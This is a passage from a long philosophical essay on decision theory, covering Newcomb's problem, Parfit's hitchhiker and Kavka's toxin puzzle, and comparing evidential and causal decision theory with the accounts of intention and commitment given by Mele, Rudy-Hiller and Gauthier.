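| Leave the $1,000, contents of the second box unknown | Takes both boxes | Leaves the $1,000 |
| Leave the $1,000, with the million in view | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |
| Leave the $1,000, with the second box visibly empty | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |

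EDT therefore supports the costly step in only one of these situations, and that support depends on the agent's ignorance. Gallow uses a smaller Newcomb problem to show how odd this can be. The player may take box L or box M, but not both. If the predictor expected her to take L, he put $100 in L and $110 in M. If he expected her to take M, he put nothing in L and $10 in M. He is right 90 per cent of the time, so the expected value under EDT is $90 for L and $20 for M, although M always contains $10 more.

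Suppose that the player is an evidentialist who will give her winnings to an orphan called Oliver. Oliver can see into the boxes and begs her to take M, as he would whatever he saw. She won't let him tell her what is in them, because she would then agree with him. The producers threaten to take $60 from Oliver unless she listens. She still refuses, because listening would lead her to take M, worth $20, while refusing leads her to take L, worth $90, which leaves Oliver with $30 after the $60 loss.

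Gallow thinks no rational agent would behave like this. An evidentialist can reply that, if the predictor remains as accurate as it has been, the Olivers whose players refuse to listen leave with $30 on average and the others with $20. The example doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that an evidentialist must defend a choice as right even though she knows she would reject it on learning what was in the boxes, whatever they contained.

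José Luis Bermúdez thinks EDT and CDT hardly ever give different advice in practice. Supposed everyday Newcomb problems include a voter who takes her own trip to the polls as evidence that people like her are voting too, though her vote will almost certainly make no difference, and a Calvinist who takes resisting temptation as evidence that God long ago chose her for heaven. According to Gallow's review, Bermúdez accepts that people face such choices, but holds that in realistic cases they can first gather the available evidence about the prediction. Their choice then gives them no new evidence about it, so followers of EDT and CDT would choose alike. If Bermúdez is right, realistic Newcomb problems resemble the hitchhiker's choice in town, where he already knows what the driver predicted.

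### How refusing in town strands the traveller

Refusing to pay looks free of charge to a traveller who is already in town. The expense comes earlier, through backward reasoning, which starts from the last choice and works back to the first:

1. In town, the traveller will have no reason to pay and will refuse.
2. In the desert she can work this out. She expects to remain rational, to want the same things and to learn nothing on the road that would change her mind, so she expects to refuse.
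3. The driver asks whether she will pay, and "yes" would be a lie.
4. The driver sees that it is a lie and leaves her there.

On the usual figures, she loses $1,000,000 to avoid losing $1,000. She can't escape by deciding in the desert to pay later because, as Parfit argued, nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. A follower of EDT does no better. He will also refuse to pay once he is in town, and can foresee this just as easily, so the driver abandons them both.

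The second step is the weakest part of the argument as an account of real people. A traveller who thinks there is a one in ten chance that gratitude will lead her to pay can truthfully tell the driver so. If the fare is $1,000, a selfish driver would accept those odds as long as the trip cost him less than $100. Only a traveller who is certain that she will act selfishly later is sure to be left behind.

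Parfit did not think cases like this refute the Self-interest Theory. According to Adams (1989), he held that the theory is indirectly self-defeating but does not fail in its own terms. If being never self-denying makes a person's life go worse, the theory itself gives that person reason to change this disposition if they can.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Many critics take the stranded traveller and the poor two-boxer as evidence that the theories advising them are flawed. *Richness and rationality* (2018), a paper by Adam Bales, sets out the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT. According to this argument, a theory of rational choice is inadequate if its followers foreseeably end up less well off than people who decide in some other way. Both sides agree that, month after month, one-boxers would collect their million and two-boxers their thousand.

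Gibbard and Harper answer that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, the irrational will get rich. Lewis changes "rewards" to "pre-rewards" so that nobody supposes the choice causes the reward. He says that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because there was no million to take by the time they chose.

On this reply, comparing their winnings is unfair because the two faced different options. The one-boxer chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and the two-boxer chose between nothing and $1,000. Each could have taken an extra $1,000, but only the two-boxer did. A test of their judgement rather than their luck would give them boxes with the same contents, and the two-boxer would then always win $1,000 more. The comparison in the hitchhiker case is unfair for the same reason, since the rescued payer reached a cash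 machine and the stranded refuser never did.

It is less clear that the reply works when we consider the whole episode, from the desert to the town. The same driver offered both travellers the same terms, but left one in the desert because she would not have paid once in town. A causalist will say that she could not, at that moment, have made herself a different sort of person. That is true, but it is a strange defence of the reasoning that made her someone who would not pay.

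Lewis did not claim to have won the argument. He concluded that one-boxers need not even concede that a clever enough predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. To show this, he imagined a predictor who leaves a million only for people he expects to choose irrationally *by the standards of EDT*. Let m₁ be the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and m₂ its probability if she takes both. EDT favours one box when m₁ exceeds m₂ by more than 0.001, since $1,000 is a thousandth of the million.

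- If m₁ is larger than m₂ by more than that, taking both boxes is the irrational choice. The predictor rewards it, so m₁ should be near 0 and m₂ near 1, which is a contradiction.
- If the difference is smaller than that, taking one box is the irrational choice. The predictor rewards it, so m₁ should be near 1 and m₂ near 0, which is again a contradiction.
- If the difference is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational and he never leaves a million. Both probabilities should then be near 0, and the tie disappears.

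The new game is therefore impossible, because a predictor who convincingly promises to reward a choice makes that choice rational according to EDT. One objection is that m₁ is undefined, and the proof fails, if an agent is certain from the start that she will take both boxes. Lewis replies that someone who is certain what she will do is no longer deliberating. He calls the result a standoff because two-boxers can consistently think that the one-boxers' wealth proves nothing, while one-boxers can consistently think that it proves a great deal.

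### Cases where evidentialists end up poorer

Lewis's proof concerns what the agent expects at the moment of choice. It does not rule out problems in which evidentialists do badly because of what they learn just before choosing. Meacham (2010) discusses two such problems in *Binding and Its Consequences*.

Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Followers of both EDT and CDT take both boxes, so a reliable predictor leaves them with $1,000, while people who would take one box whatever they saw get $1 million. Anyone who judges a decision theory by how much money its followers get must therefore reject EDT as well as CDT. The hitchhiker case supports the same conclusion, but there the loser is left in the desert.

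In the other case, from Frank Arntzenius, causalists end up richer than evidentialists. The Yankees play ten games against the Red Sox and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the gambler whether she will win it. An evidentialist who hears that she will win would rather win $2 than $1, so she backs the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2, so she backs the Red Sox again. Over ten games she can expect to lose $7. The causalist ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7.

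Evidentialists can therefore no longer say that people who think as they do are generally richer. This doesn't vindicate CDT, and Meacham notes that one might conclude instead that both theories are unsatisfactory.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, think the taunt is a weak argument. A two-boxer can reply "why ain't you richer?", since the one-boxer has left $1,000 behind. They quote James Joyce on an exchange in which Rachel, a two-boxer, asks Irene why she left the money, and Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Joyce objects that Irene has changed the subject, because Rachel knows why she isn't rich but still hasn't heard why Irene left the $1,000. For Bourne and Caddick Bourne, missing out makes either player look absurd, like a character in a comedy, but not irrational. They offer this to explain the quarrel and don't try to say who is right.

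In *Two-boxing is irrational*, Noonan challenges the two-boxer differently, by asking what she is trying to achieve. Once she thinks she will take both boxes, she expects to get $1,000. Noonan argues that she can describe her aim only as getting more than she *would* have got otherwise, and he doesn't find this an intelligible justification. But it is an ordinary aim. A patient who takes a painkiller for a headache that will still hurt wants it to hurt less than it otherwise would.

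### Binding oneself in advance

Followers of CDT have no objection to precommitment if they can arrange it in time. A traveller who could bind herself in the desert to pay would cause the driver to rescue her, gaining a life worth $1,000,000 for a fare of $1,000. She should be willing to spend up to $999,000 more to bind herself. A future player of Newcomb's game should also pay up to $999,000, the difference between $1,000,000 and $1,000, to bind herself to taking only one box before a perfect predictor examines her.

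The timing of a commitment matters more to a causalist than to an evidentialist. After the prediction, a causalist would refuse to bind herself to take one box, even if doing so were free, because it would cause nothing good. With transparent boxes, an evidentialist would still bind herself then, provided she hadn't yet looked, because binding herself would be good evidence that the million was there.

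The contract in the toxin puzzle forbids such arrangements, and Arbital's driver won't accept one. It is hard to know how to judge a theory whose followers do badly only when they can't bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend the theory with a case without a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end within a finite time. She may keep any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden.

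Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece won't affect whether she takes the others. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will be expelled even if she refuses this one, and if she isn't, taking this one won't get her expelled. Either way she gets more apple by taking it, so she does, and the same argument applies to every other piece. In Meacham's version the whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility and expulsion is worth -10, so Eve ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused everything. Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because when the next piece arrives she has the same reason to take it.

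If Eve could bind herself at the start, she would commit to taking some large finite number of pieces and stay in the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They compare her to a row of advisers in separate cubicles, each advising on one piece. Adviser 37 wants only what is best for Eve and can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. They also reject the idea that Eve's sequence of choices is irrational even though each choice is rational. They argue that people make decisions one at a time, and that a norm for whole sequences could not motivate anyone.

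The stranded traveller could offer the same excuse, that her reasoning was sound in the desert and would have been sound in town, and that a binding contract would have saved her.

Meacham turns this defence into a general rule, the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, confirmed to him that this was their position. Meacham shows that the principle works against causal decision theory. An evidentialist who can bind herself will commit to taking only one transparent box before she looks, and to betting on the Yankees before the predictor speaks, so neither case counts against EDT. But a causalist may face a predictor who made the prediction before she was born. Binding herself can't influence that prediction, so she still takes both boxes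 and gets $1,000. If we accept the Binding Principle, "why ain'cha rich?" is therefore an argument for EDT again.

Meacham then argues that we should drop the principle. Saying that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself only means that she would be fine in a different situation. Omniscient people would also escape a theory's bad advice, but that doesn't excuse its advice to ordinary people. He accepts the weaker claim that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result if *no* rule of choice could avoid it without binding. This doesn't excuse the standard theories, because other rules do avoid Eve's bad result without binding. One is his own "cohesive decision theory", under which the agent does whatever she would have bound herself to do from the start.

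This objection seems right. A traveller who followed such a rule would get a lift without a contract, so a stranded traveller can't say that every kind of reasoner would have been stranded. But the objection shows only that CDT and EDT have a disadvantage in these cases. A causalist can accept that disadvantage and say that the other rule has a worse one, since it tells people to pay in town when paying gains them nothing.

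Gallow gives causalists a harder case, in which they can't blame unequal opportunities. Three boxes, A, B and C, are arranged in a circle. A predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time, and whose errors are split evenly between the other two boxes, leaves empty the box he expects the player to end up with. He puts $100 in the next box round and a bill for $100 in the one after that. The player tells an assistant which box she wants. Before fetching it, the assistant offers to swap it for the next box round if the player pays $60. The player can no longer choose the third box.

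Suppose she asked for A. B is worth $100 more than A if the predictor expected A or B, and $200 less if he expected C. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he expected C, whichever of the two she takes. On average, B is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70 more than A, so a follower of CDT pays the $60 to switch. The same happens if she starts with B or C, and knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help her.

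Yet the box she ends up with is worth nothing on average, since it is equally likely to contain the $100 or the bill, so she loses $60 a game. She could have had the same box for free by asking for it at the start and declining the exchange, which would have left her $60 better off whatever the predictor did. Each of her two choices is rational according to CDT, but together they are worse than another pair she could have chosen. The traveller's case is less damaging to CDT in this respect, because a causalist can still say that the driver gave payers and refusers different opportunities.

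Gallow nevertheless advises causalists to accept the loss, which he calls an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Herders who share a pasture can ruin it even though each of them acts sensibly, and a person who can't bind her later self may likewise end up worse off even though each of her choices is sensible. He adds that evidentialists lose money in other sequences of choices, citing an example by Ian Wells that Arif Ahmed disputes. Causalists and evidentialists could both avoid the objection, he says, by holding that a rational agent forms the best plan at the outset and then has reason to stick to it, other things being equal.

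## Can a rational person intend to drink the toxin?

A plan that includes drinking the toxin is only useful to the agent if she can form it. She has until midnight to do so, and if she succeeds she will be a millionaire by morning. Kavka thought she would fail, or at least find it extremely hard, without the tricks her contract forbids. She would happily be ill for a day in exchange for the money, so fear of the illness isn't what stops her.

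### Kavka's argument

His reasoning has five steps:

1. To intend an act is to be disposed to do it because of reasons for doing it, which are features of the act or its possible consequences that the agent values.
2. So nobody can intend an act they have no reason to do, at least when they have substantial reasons not to do it.
3. In the afternoon the agent will have no reason to drink, since the million will already be in her account or not, and she will have a good reason not to, since the toxin would make her ill.
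4. She knows this at midnight.
5. So she cannot intend at midnight to drink the toxin.

The first step matters most, and Kavka contrasts it with two other views of intention. If an intention were an inner performance, or a command that people give themselves, the agent would only have to watch the clock and perform it at midnight. If it were a decision, and decisions were fully under her control, she would also have no trouble. He thinks the difficulty of the task shows that both views are wrong. The fourth step explains why the contract forbids her to forget the facts of the case.

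He compares intention with belief. Suppose the billionaire offered a million dollars for believing at midnight that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The offer would be an excellent reason to want the belief, but it wouldn't be evidence about where the tower is, and someone who knows it is in Paris can't change her mind just because she would profit. In the same way, he argues, our reasons for action limit what we can intend, so our intentions are only partly voluntary.

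The comparison also helps to explain the forbidden tricks. Someone offered a million to believe that her kitchen window is open can open it to give herself evidence. Hiring a hitman similarly supports an intention by giving the agent a reason to drink. A hypnotist would produce the belief or the intention without any evidence or reason. The contract forbids both hiring a hitman and using a hypnotist, so the agent has to form the intention by thinking about the facts as they are.

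### Reasons to intend and reasons to drink

A reason to intend an act is something good about having the intention, while a reason to do the act is something good about doing it. People usually have both reasons or neither. If a neighbour offers someone $50 to mow his lawn on Saturday, the $50 is a reason to mow, and she intends to mow because of it. She would not get the money if she formed the intention but never mowed. The billionaire, however, pays only for the intention, so the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin but not a reason to drink it.

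Kavka thinks we get confused here because we judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act is rational. When the two standards conflict, the agent must either act irrationally, fail to form an intention that would benefit her, or become less rational in some other way, such as by losing her correct belief that she can win without drinking.

Some philosophers, including Pamela Hieronymi and Nishi Shah, take a stricter view than Kavka's. They hold that only reasons for an act can lead someone to intend it through deliberation, so the million is the wrong kind of reason. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, thinks this goes too far, because people do seem to form intentions for the sake of having them. For example, a traveller who can't choose between two hotels may settle on one tonight so that she can stop thinking about it and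 get some work done. She benefits from having decided. But she also has a reason to stay at either hotel, so her case is consistent with Kavka's weaker claim that an intention needs some reason for the act.

In *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, Semerani (2025) notes that people can intend to do things they have reasons against doing, and that the benefit of having an intention can lead them to intend something they have no particular reason to do. The more precise question is why such a benefit apparently can't lead them to intend something they have reasons *against* doing. Semerani thinks this is the real question behind the puzzle and that the usual explanations don't answer it.

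### Mele's toxin drinker

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, asks whether someone could win the million while having no reason to drink. He adds a condition to the contract that the agent must be convinced at midnight that she will have no reason to drink the next day. This disqualifies people who are committed to carrying out whatever they intend, because their commitment would give them a reason to drink.

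In the first of Mele's cases, a man puts the toxin in his favourite afternoon drink, tea, knowing that he will have forgotten about it by the next day. At midnight he intends to drink the toxin unintentionally while sipping his tea. He will have a reason to drink tea but none to drink toxin. He doesn't get paid, because the contract forbids forgetting, but Mele thinks the case shows that an intention need not rest on a reason for the intended act. That is debatable, since one could say that the man intends only to drink his tea and merely expects to drink the toxin.

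The main case, which is better, concerns a man called Ted, who has always ended up drinking any toxin near him. At first he mistook toxins for water or iced tea, and later he drank them while sleepwalking. He is now convinced that an evil genius will make him drink any toxin that won't kill him, unless the genius knows that he will drink it intentionally. Ted can control only whether he drinks intentionally, and he doesn't mind either way. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it for a reason.

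When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted realises that he is going to be ill anyway and might as well be paid for it. He decides to drink the toxin the next day in a milkshake, to hide the taste. He can be confident that he won't change his mind once he has the money, because doing so wouldn't spare him the illness. Mele compares this to tossing a coin between two equally good options. The coin doesn't make either option better, but people can still form an intention because of how it lands. Similarly, Ted uses the prize to decide whether he will drink intentionally or unintentionally.

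If Ted's story is coherent, he intends to drink the toxin, and then intentionally drinks it, without any reason for drinking it. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that this was logically impossible. Mele concludes that the rest of us can't form the intention because nobody can consciously intend to do something while convinced that they won't even try to do it. Most people see no reason to drink, so they are convinced that they will never pick up the vial, whereas Ted is convinced that he will drink.

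Mele holds that Ted's intention is rational at midnight because he gains from having it and loses nothing. By the afternoon it may be neither rational nor irrational, since by then he has no reason to keep it or to drop it.

Mele admits that only people who expect to do something regardless of what they intend can be in Ted's position. Kavka pointed out to him that such people may exist. For example, a president might believe that surviving generals would retaliate after a nuclear attack regardless of his orders. He could then form the intention to retaliate, and announce it as a deterrent, without having any reason to retaliate.

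Ted is a counterexample to the claim that every intention rests on a reason for the intended act. But Kavka's second step is only that a person can't intend an act without a reason for it *at least when they have substantial reasons not to do it*. Ted dislikes being ill, but he can't avoid it. On one conception of reasons that Mele considers, nobody has a reason to do what they know they cannot do, so Ted has no reason not to drink. If we accept this conception, Ted is not a counterexample to Kavka's qualified claim. Ted can win because he couldn't have avoided the illness, while an ordinary agent could stay well by not drinking.

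### Is the missing reason a justification or a motive?

Rudy-Hiller agrees that Ted can win but offers a different explanation. He distinguishes *normative* reasons, which justify an act, from *motivating* reasons, which explain what moved the agent to do it. People who ask why someone committed a terrible crime want to know the motive and don't expect a justification.

He argues that intentions don't require normative reasons. Weak-willed people intend things they think they shouldn't do, and some people pursue things because they are bad. But he thinks intentions do require the possibility of a motive. On his principle, an agent cannot intend to do something later if she believes she will then have no motivating reason that could explain her doing it intentionally.

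The requirement is modest. It only rules out intending an act that the agent believes she will have no motive to do. She need not have an explanation in mind or approve of her motive. Rudy-Hiller defends the requirement by appealing to the kind of control that intentions give us. A person who has formed an intention can still reconsider before she acts, so she must be able to see herself doing the act when the time comes. She can't do that if she thinks nothing could move her to do it.

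An ordinary agent in the toxin puzzle believes that nothing will move her to drink, but Ted can explain that he is drinking because he formed the intention and has no reason to revoke it. Rudy-Hiller counts this as a motive, with the intention taking the place of the usual desire. He thinks it also explains the belief that Mele relies on, because Ted can see what would move him to drink and so isn't convinced that he won't try.

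Rudy-Hiller uses a more realistic example to defend the claim that someone can intend to do what they regard as inevitable. Laura, who has Tourette syndrome, is stuck in a boring philosophy talk. She can tell that within a minute she will start to curse involuntarily, so she decides to curse at once, perhaps to gain some sense of control. Her cursing is intentional even though she would have cursed anyway.

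The problem with this account is that Ted's motive seems to be available to everyone. An ordinary agent who did form the intention to drink could presumably also say that she was drinking because she intended to. The obvious reply is that she would have a reason to revoke the intention, since drinking would make her ill. But then her reason *against* drinking explains the difference between her and Ted, as it did for Kavka's qualified claim. Rudy-Hiller also accepts that ordinary people sometimes act out of sheer wilfulness, doing something only because they have formed the intention to do it. A sufficiently wilful person who knew this about herself would satisfy his principle and might win the million, though few people would call her rational.

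### The argument that she can form the intention

Others think that a rational person can intend to drink the toxin. One way to argue for this is to judge the intention by what the agent gets from the whole episode instead of what she can still gain in the afternoon:

1. The most profitable course is to form the intention and later abandon it, but she cannot plan this, since someone who plans to change her mind doesn't have the intention.
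2. Of the courses that she can plan, the best is to form the intention and drink, which brings her the million and a day's illness. If she never forms the intention, she gets nothing.
3. The fact that an intention belongs to the best course she can plan is a reason to form it.
4. An agent with enough control over her intentions can therefore form this one rationally. An agent without that control has a psychological limitation, which doesn't show that the intention would be irrational.

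Supporters of this argument can make it more persuasive by replacing the toxin with a small payment. Suppose that the billionaire pays the million to anyone who intends to hand back one dollar of it afterwards. The agent gains nothing by returning the dollar, just as she gains nothing by drinking the toxin. If that makes it impossible for a rational person to intend to drink, she can't intend to return the dollar either. It seems absurd that she would therefore miss out on $999,999.

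They can also raise the prize until trying to form the intention is worthwhile even if success is unlikely. If a day's illness is as bad as losing $100,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of forming the intention and then drinking is worth $900. An agent should try if doing so takes less than $900 worth of effort.

The argument seems at first to avoid the forbidden tricks. The agent doesn't hire anyone or forget anything, and nobody will punish her if she leaves the vial alone. She only thinks about the episode as a whole. But the second step assumes that she can plan to drink, which is the point in dispute. She can't plan to form the intention and then drop it, because she would foresee dropping it. If she expects to do whatever is best for her in the afternoon, she can foresee that she won't drink. She can plan to drink only if she expects the whole episode to matter to her once the money has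 arrived. This brings the argument close to David Gauthier and Edward McClennen's view that drinking is itself rational, which Mele (1996) criticises in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*.

The dollar example is less decisive than it looks. Most people could intend to return a dollar, but they could easily find a reason to do it, such as gratitude to the billionaire or a feeling that keeping it would be mean. Almost any such motive outweighs a dollar, and then the intention is an ordinary one. If we stipulate that the agent cares only about money, and that even a dollar matters to her, it is much less clear that she can form the intention.

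A larger prize gives her more reason to try to form the intention, but it doesn't give her a way to do so. With the tricks forbidden, she can only repeat to herself that she will drink, and there is little reason to think this would work better for ten million.

### Wapner's model and an experimental test

The mathematical model by Wapner runs into the same gap between what would pay and what a person can do. Besides the two options already described, the player in his example can intend to drink but deny it, or admit that she has no such intention. The expected values of all four are:

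| | Tells the truth about her intention | Lies about her intention |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| Does not intend to drink | $100,000 | $200,000 |

According to the model, she should form the intention and say so. If the detector is perfect, she should still form the intention as long as the prize is worth more to her than avoiding the illness, but it no longer matters whether she tells the truth.

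Wapner thinks the model fails because, for the reason Kavka gave, a rational player can't choose the top row of the table. The best she can do is claim falsely that she intends to drink and hope that the detector misses the lie. He puts the accuracy of present-day lie detection at 70 to 80 per cent, which would make the lie worth between $200,000 and $300,000 on average, though it would be worth nothing against the perfect scanner in the original puzzle.

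A less rational player could have a far better chance of winning the million. Wapner imagines someone who believes that drinking on Thursday can affect whether the money arrives on Wednesday. This person could sincerely intend to drink. But she would have lost the correct belief that drinking is unnecessary, so her case doesn't show that a fully rational person can form the intention.

Wapner suggests testing whether people think they have to drink to make their stated intention genuine, and says that he knows of no such study. In *Toxic intentions*, Buckwalter and Turri (2024) report three experiments based on the puzzle and conclude that our concept of intention doesn't require a practical reason for the intended act, and that people regard intentions as being as voluntary as decisions. This counts against anyone who says that an intention requires such a reason by definition. But people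 may be wrong about which intentions they could form, so the results don't show that anyone would pass the scan at midnight.

### Does the hitchhiker need an intention?

The billionaire pays for an intention, whereas the driver in the desert wants to know whether the traveller will pay. She could truthfully say that she will without intending to, as long as she had good grounds for expecting it. Rudy-Hiller notes that if the only explanation for a future act is a mechanism that bypasses the agent's control, she can predict the act but cannot intend it. Suppose the traveller always panics and hands over her money when someone looks at her expectantly, and that she thinks this is a weakness and would stop it if she could. She can still honestly tell the driver that he will get his fare, and a driver who only wants the money should be satisfied. In the toxin puzzle a prediction is not enough.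 Before midnight, Ted already expected that he would drink, but he still had to form the intention in order to be paid.

So the traveller needs only a true belief that she will pay. But if she is selfish and clear-headed, this belief is as hard to acquire as the intention to drink the toxin, because wanting to be rescued is not evidence that she will pay.

People often come to know what they will do by deciding to do it. Parfit argues that the motorist cannot do this, because she cannot simply decide to keep her word. His argument is close to Mele's diagnosis of the toxin puzzle, since both depend on what the agent already believes she will do.

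But a less selfish traveller can easily avoid this problem. Rudy-Hiller cites Gauthier's example of someone who forms an intention to help another person later because that is the only way to get help now. Most people in that position would have some motive to return the help, such as gratitude or a dislike of cheating, and if they knew this, they could both expect and intend to return it. The toxin agent has no such motive, because her being ill for a day would help nobody.

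## If it pays to form an intention, is it rational to carry it out?

Gauthier (1994) argues in *Assure and Threaten* that even a selfish and clear-headed person can intend to drink the toxin, because drinking it would be rational. Kavka concludes that she cannot intend at midnight to drink, because she would gain nothing by drinking the next afternoon. Gauthier instead asks which way of making decisions would serve her best over the whole episode. If that way leads her to drink, she will have sufficient reason to drink in the afternoon, and she can foresee this at midnight.

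Gauthier had defended versions of this idea since 1975. In the mid-1980s he thought that a rational agent should carry out a threat of retaliation even after it had failed to deter anyone. By 1994 he had given up this view about threats, but he still thought that a rational agent should drink the toxin.

### Gauthier's earlier view

In a 1984 article on deterrence, Gauthier held that if it is rational for someone to intend to do something in the circumstances she expects, then it is rational for her to do it when those circumstances arise, whatever she prefers by then. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, calls this the Rational Action Principle. Normally an intention is rational because the act is. It is rational to intend to mow a lawn, for example, because it is rational to mow it. In the toxin puzzle, the principle reverses this and makes drinking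 rational because it was rational to intend to drink.

Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) applies the idea to dispositions. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) quotes the book's rule that a disposition is rational if and only if a person who has it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition. Rational acts are then the ones that express a rational disposition. The disposition to keep her word gets the traveller home, so it is rational for her to have it, and paying the driver is rational because it expresses that disposition. This works only if other people can tell to some extent what a person's dispositions are, and Gauthier assumed that they could.

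On both versions, whether the agent should carry on depends on what she could expect beforehand. If she had allowed for things going badly, and they do, she should still carry on.

### The 1994 test

In 1994, Gauthier returned to Hume's example of two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. The farmer whose crop is ready first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. He is a poor liar and she is a good judge of sincerity, so she will help him only if he sincerely assures her that he will help her in return. He can't give that assurance sincerely if he thinks he will have sufficient reason not to help her.

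An objector suggests that the weight of a reason might change over time. The farmer might give most weight to the fact that helping each other is his best option while he wants help, and then to the fact that he would be better off staying at home once his own harvest is in. Gauthier replies that this wouldn't get the farmer any help, because the farmer would know in advance how he would later weigh his reasons, so his assurance would be insincere.

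Gauthier therefore thinks a rational person's earlier commitments must sometimes limit her later choices. He calls a later act *intentionally compatible* with earlier acts if she could have done the earlier acts intentionally while consciously intending to do the later one. Leaving a plane ticket unused is compatible with having bought it, because people can buy tickets they don't intend to use. Keeping the fare is not compatible with having sincerely told the driver she would pay.

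Requiring compatibility every time would be too strict. A man might sincerely promise to meet a friend tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Breaking the promise would be rational if his friend would hardly mind.

Gauthier also considers a rule that binds people only to commitments that were rational when they made them, but he finds it too lax. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something worth $100 to him, when he should have known that the seller would take $50. His offer was irrational, so under this rule he could take the goods and pay nothing. But a seller who knew he reviewed his offers this way would never hand anything over.

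Gauthier's own test compares two expectations:

1. how well the agent's life will go if she does the best act that is compatible with her commitment
2. how well it would have gone if she had made no such commitment.

If the first is at least as good as the second, she should do the best compatible act. If it is worse, the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and she should do whatever is now best for her. The buyer should therefore pay his $100, and the man with the interview should stay at home and prepare.

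The second expectation is only a benchmark, because nobody can go back and choose it. Let N be what the agent would have got without the commitment. When she has already received the benefit B and the costly step costs c, she should follow through if

B − c ≥ N.

A follower of causal decision theory instead compares B − c with B, and so always refuses.

### Applying the test to assurances and threats

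Both agents end up much better off by carrying out their intentions than if they had never formed them. Paying leaves the traveller at −$1,000, but she would be at −$1,000,000 if she had never assured the driver that she would pay. If a day's illness is as bad as losing $100,000, drinking the toxin leaves the toxin agent at $900,000, and she would have had nothing if she had never intended to drink. So by this standard the traveller should pay and the toxin agent should drink, although each could still do better by refusing.

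The answer is different for threats. Gauthier describes two farms on a lane that leads to a public road. The farmers have always maintained the shared stretch together, but the one further along plans to stop helping, because her neighbour needs the lane and will look after it anyway. He threatens to let it fall into ruin if she stops.

Gauthier only ranks the outcomes, but invented figures can show how the test applies. Suppose a usable lane is worth $1,000 a year to each farmer and costs $600 a year to maintain. If they share the work, each gains $700. If the man does it alone, he gains $400 and his neighbour gains $1,000. If nobody does it, neither gains anything. She would rather share the work than lose the lane, so his threat should work if she believes it. But suppose she stops anyway. If he carries out the threat and stops too, he gains nothing, whereas he would have gained $400 if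 he had never made it. Carrying out the threat therefore fails the test, and he should maintain the lane.

| | Carries out the commitment | Had never made it | Does what is now best | Choice under the 1994 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller in town | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | $0 | Pays |
| Toxin agent in the afternoon | $900,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | Drinks |
| Farmer whose threat has failed | $0 | $400 | $400 | Maintains the lane |

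The cases differ because the traveller has to pay only if her assurance has worked, by which time she has a benefit to weigh against the cost, whereas the farmer has to abandon the lane only if his threat has failed. Since he threatened to do something that would hurt him more than giving way, carrying out the threat will normally leave him worse off than if he had never made it.

It also matters what would have happened without the commitment. Suppose the traveller learns in town that the driver felt sorry for her and would have taken her whatever she said. Then N is $0 and paying leaves her worse off than saying nothing would have, so by Gauthier's test she can keep her money.

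The transparent Newcomb problem contains both patterns. Suppose an agent hears the rules before the prediction and resolves to take one box. If she then sees the million, she should leave the $1,000, because doing so gives her $1,000,000 rather than the $1,000 she could have expected without the resolution. If the second box is empty, leaving the $1,000 gives her nothing, so she should take it. A predictor who fills the box only for people who would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million will fill it for her.

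### Commitments that turn out badly

Some assurances also turn out badly. Gauthier gives a version of the harvest in which luck affects what the farmer gains by helping. If neither helps, he gets 5 and his neighbour gets 9. If they help each other, she gets 10, and he has an 80 per cent chance of 8 and a 20 per cent chance of 0. If she helps him and he doesn't help her, he gets 10 and she gets 0.

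Before the harvest, he expects 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 from helping each other, which is more than 5. But if he is unlucky, returning the help will leave him with 0, and by the 1994 test he should then refuse. The most he can sincerely promise is to help if he is lucky. That promise is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to his neighbour, who gets 9 by working alone, so she turns him down. He ends up with 5, although on Gauthier's earlier view he could have made an unconditional promise and expected 6.4.

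Gauthier abandoned the earlier view despite this, because he thinks that someone whose threat has failed now knows that making it wasn't her best course, though she made it because she believed it was. She learns this even if she knew that the threat was likely to fail and everything else is as she expected. If she carries it out, she ignores what she has learned. The traveller in town has learned nothing of the kind, because her assurance had the effect she wanted.

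This argument seems to prove too much. A man who loses a $10 bet at favourable odds has also learned that he would have been better off not betting. Few people would say he therefore has no reason to pay, and nobody would bet with him if he believed that.

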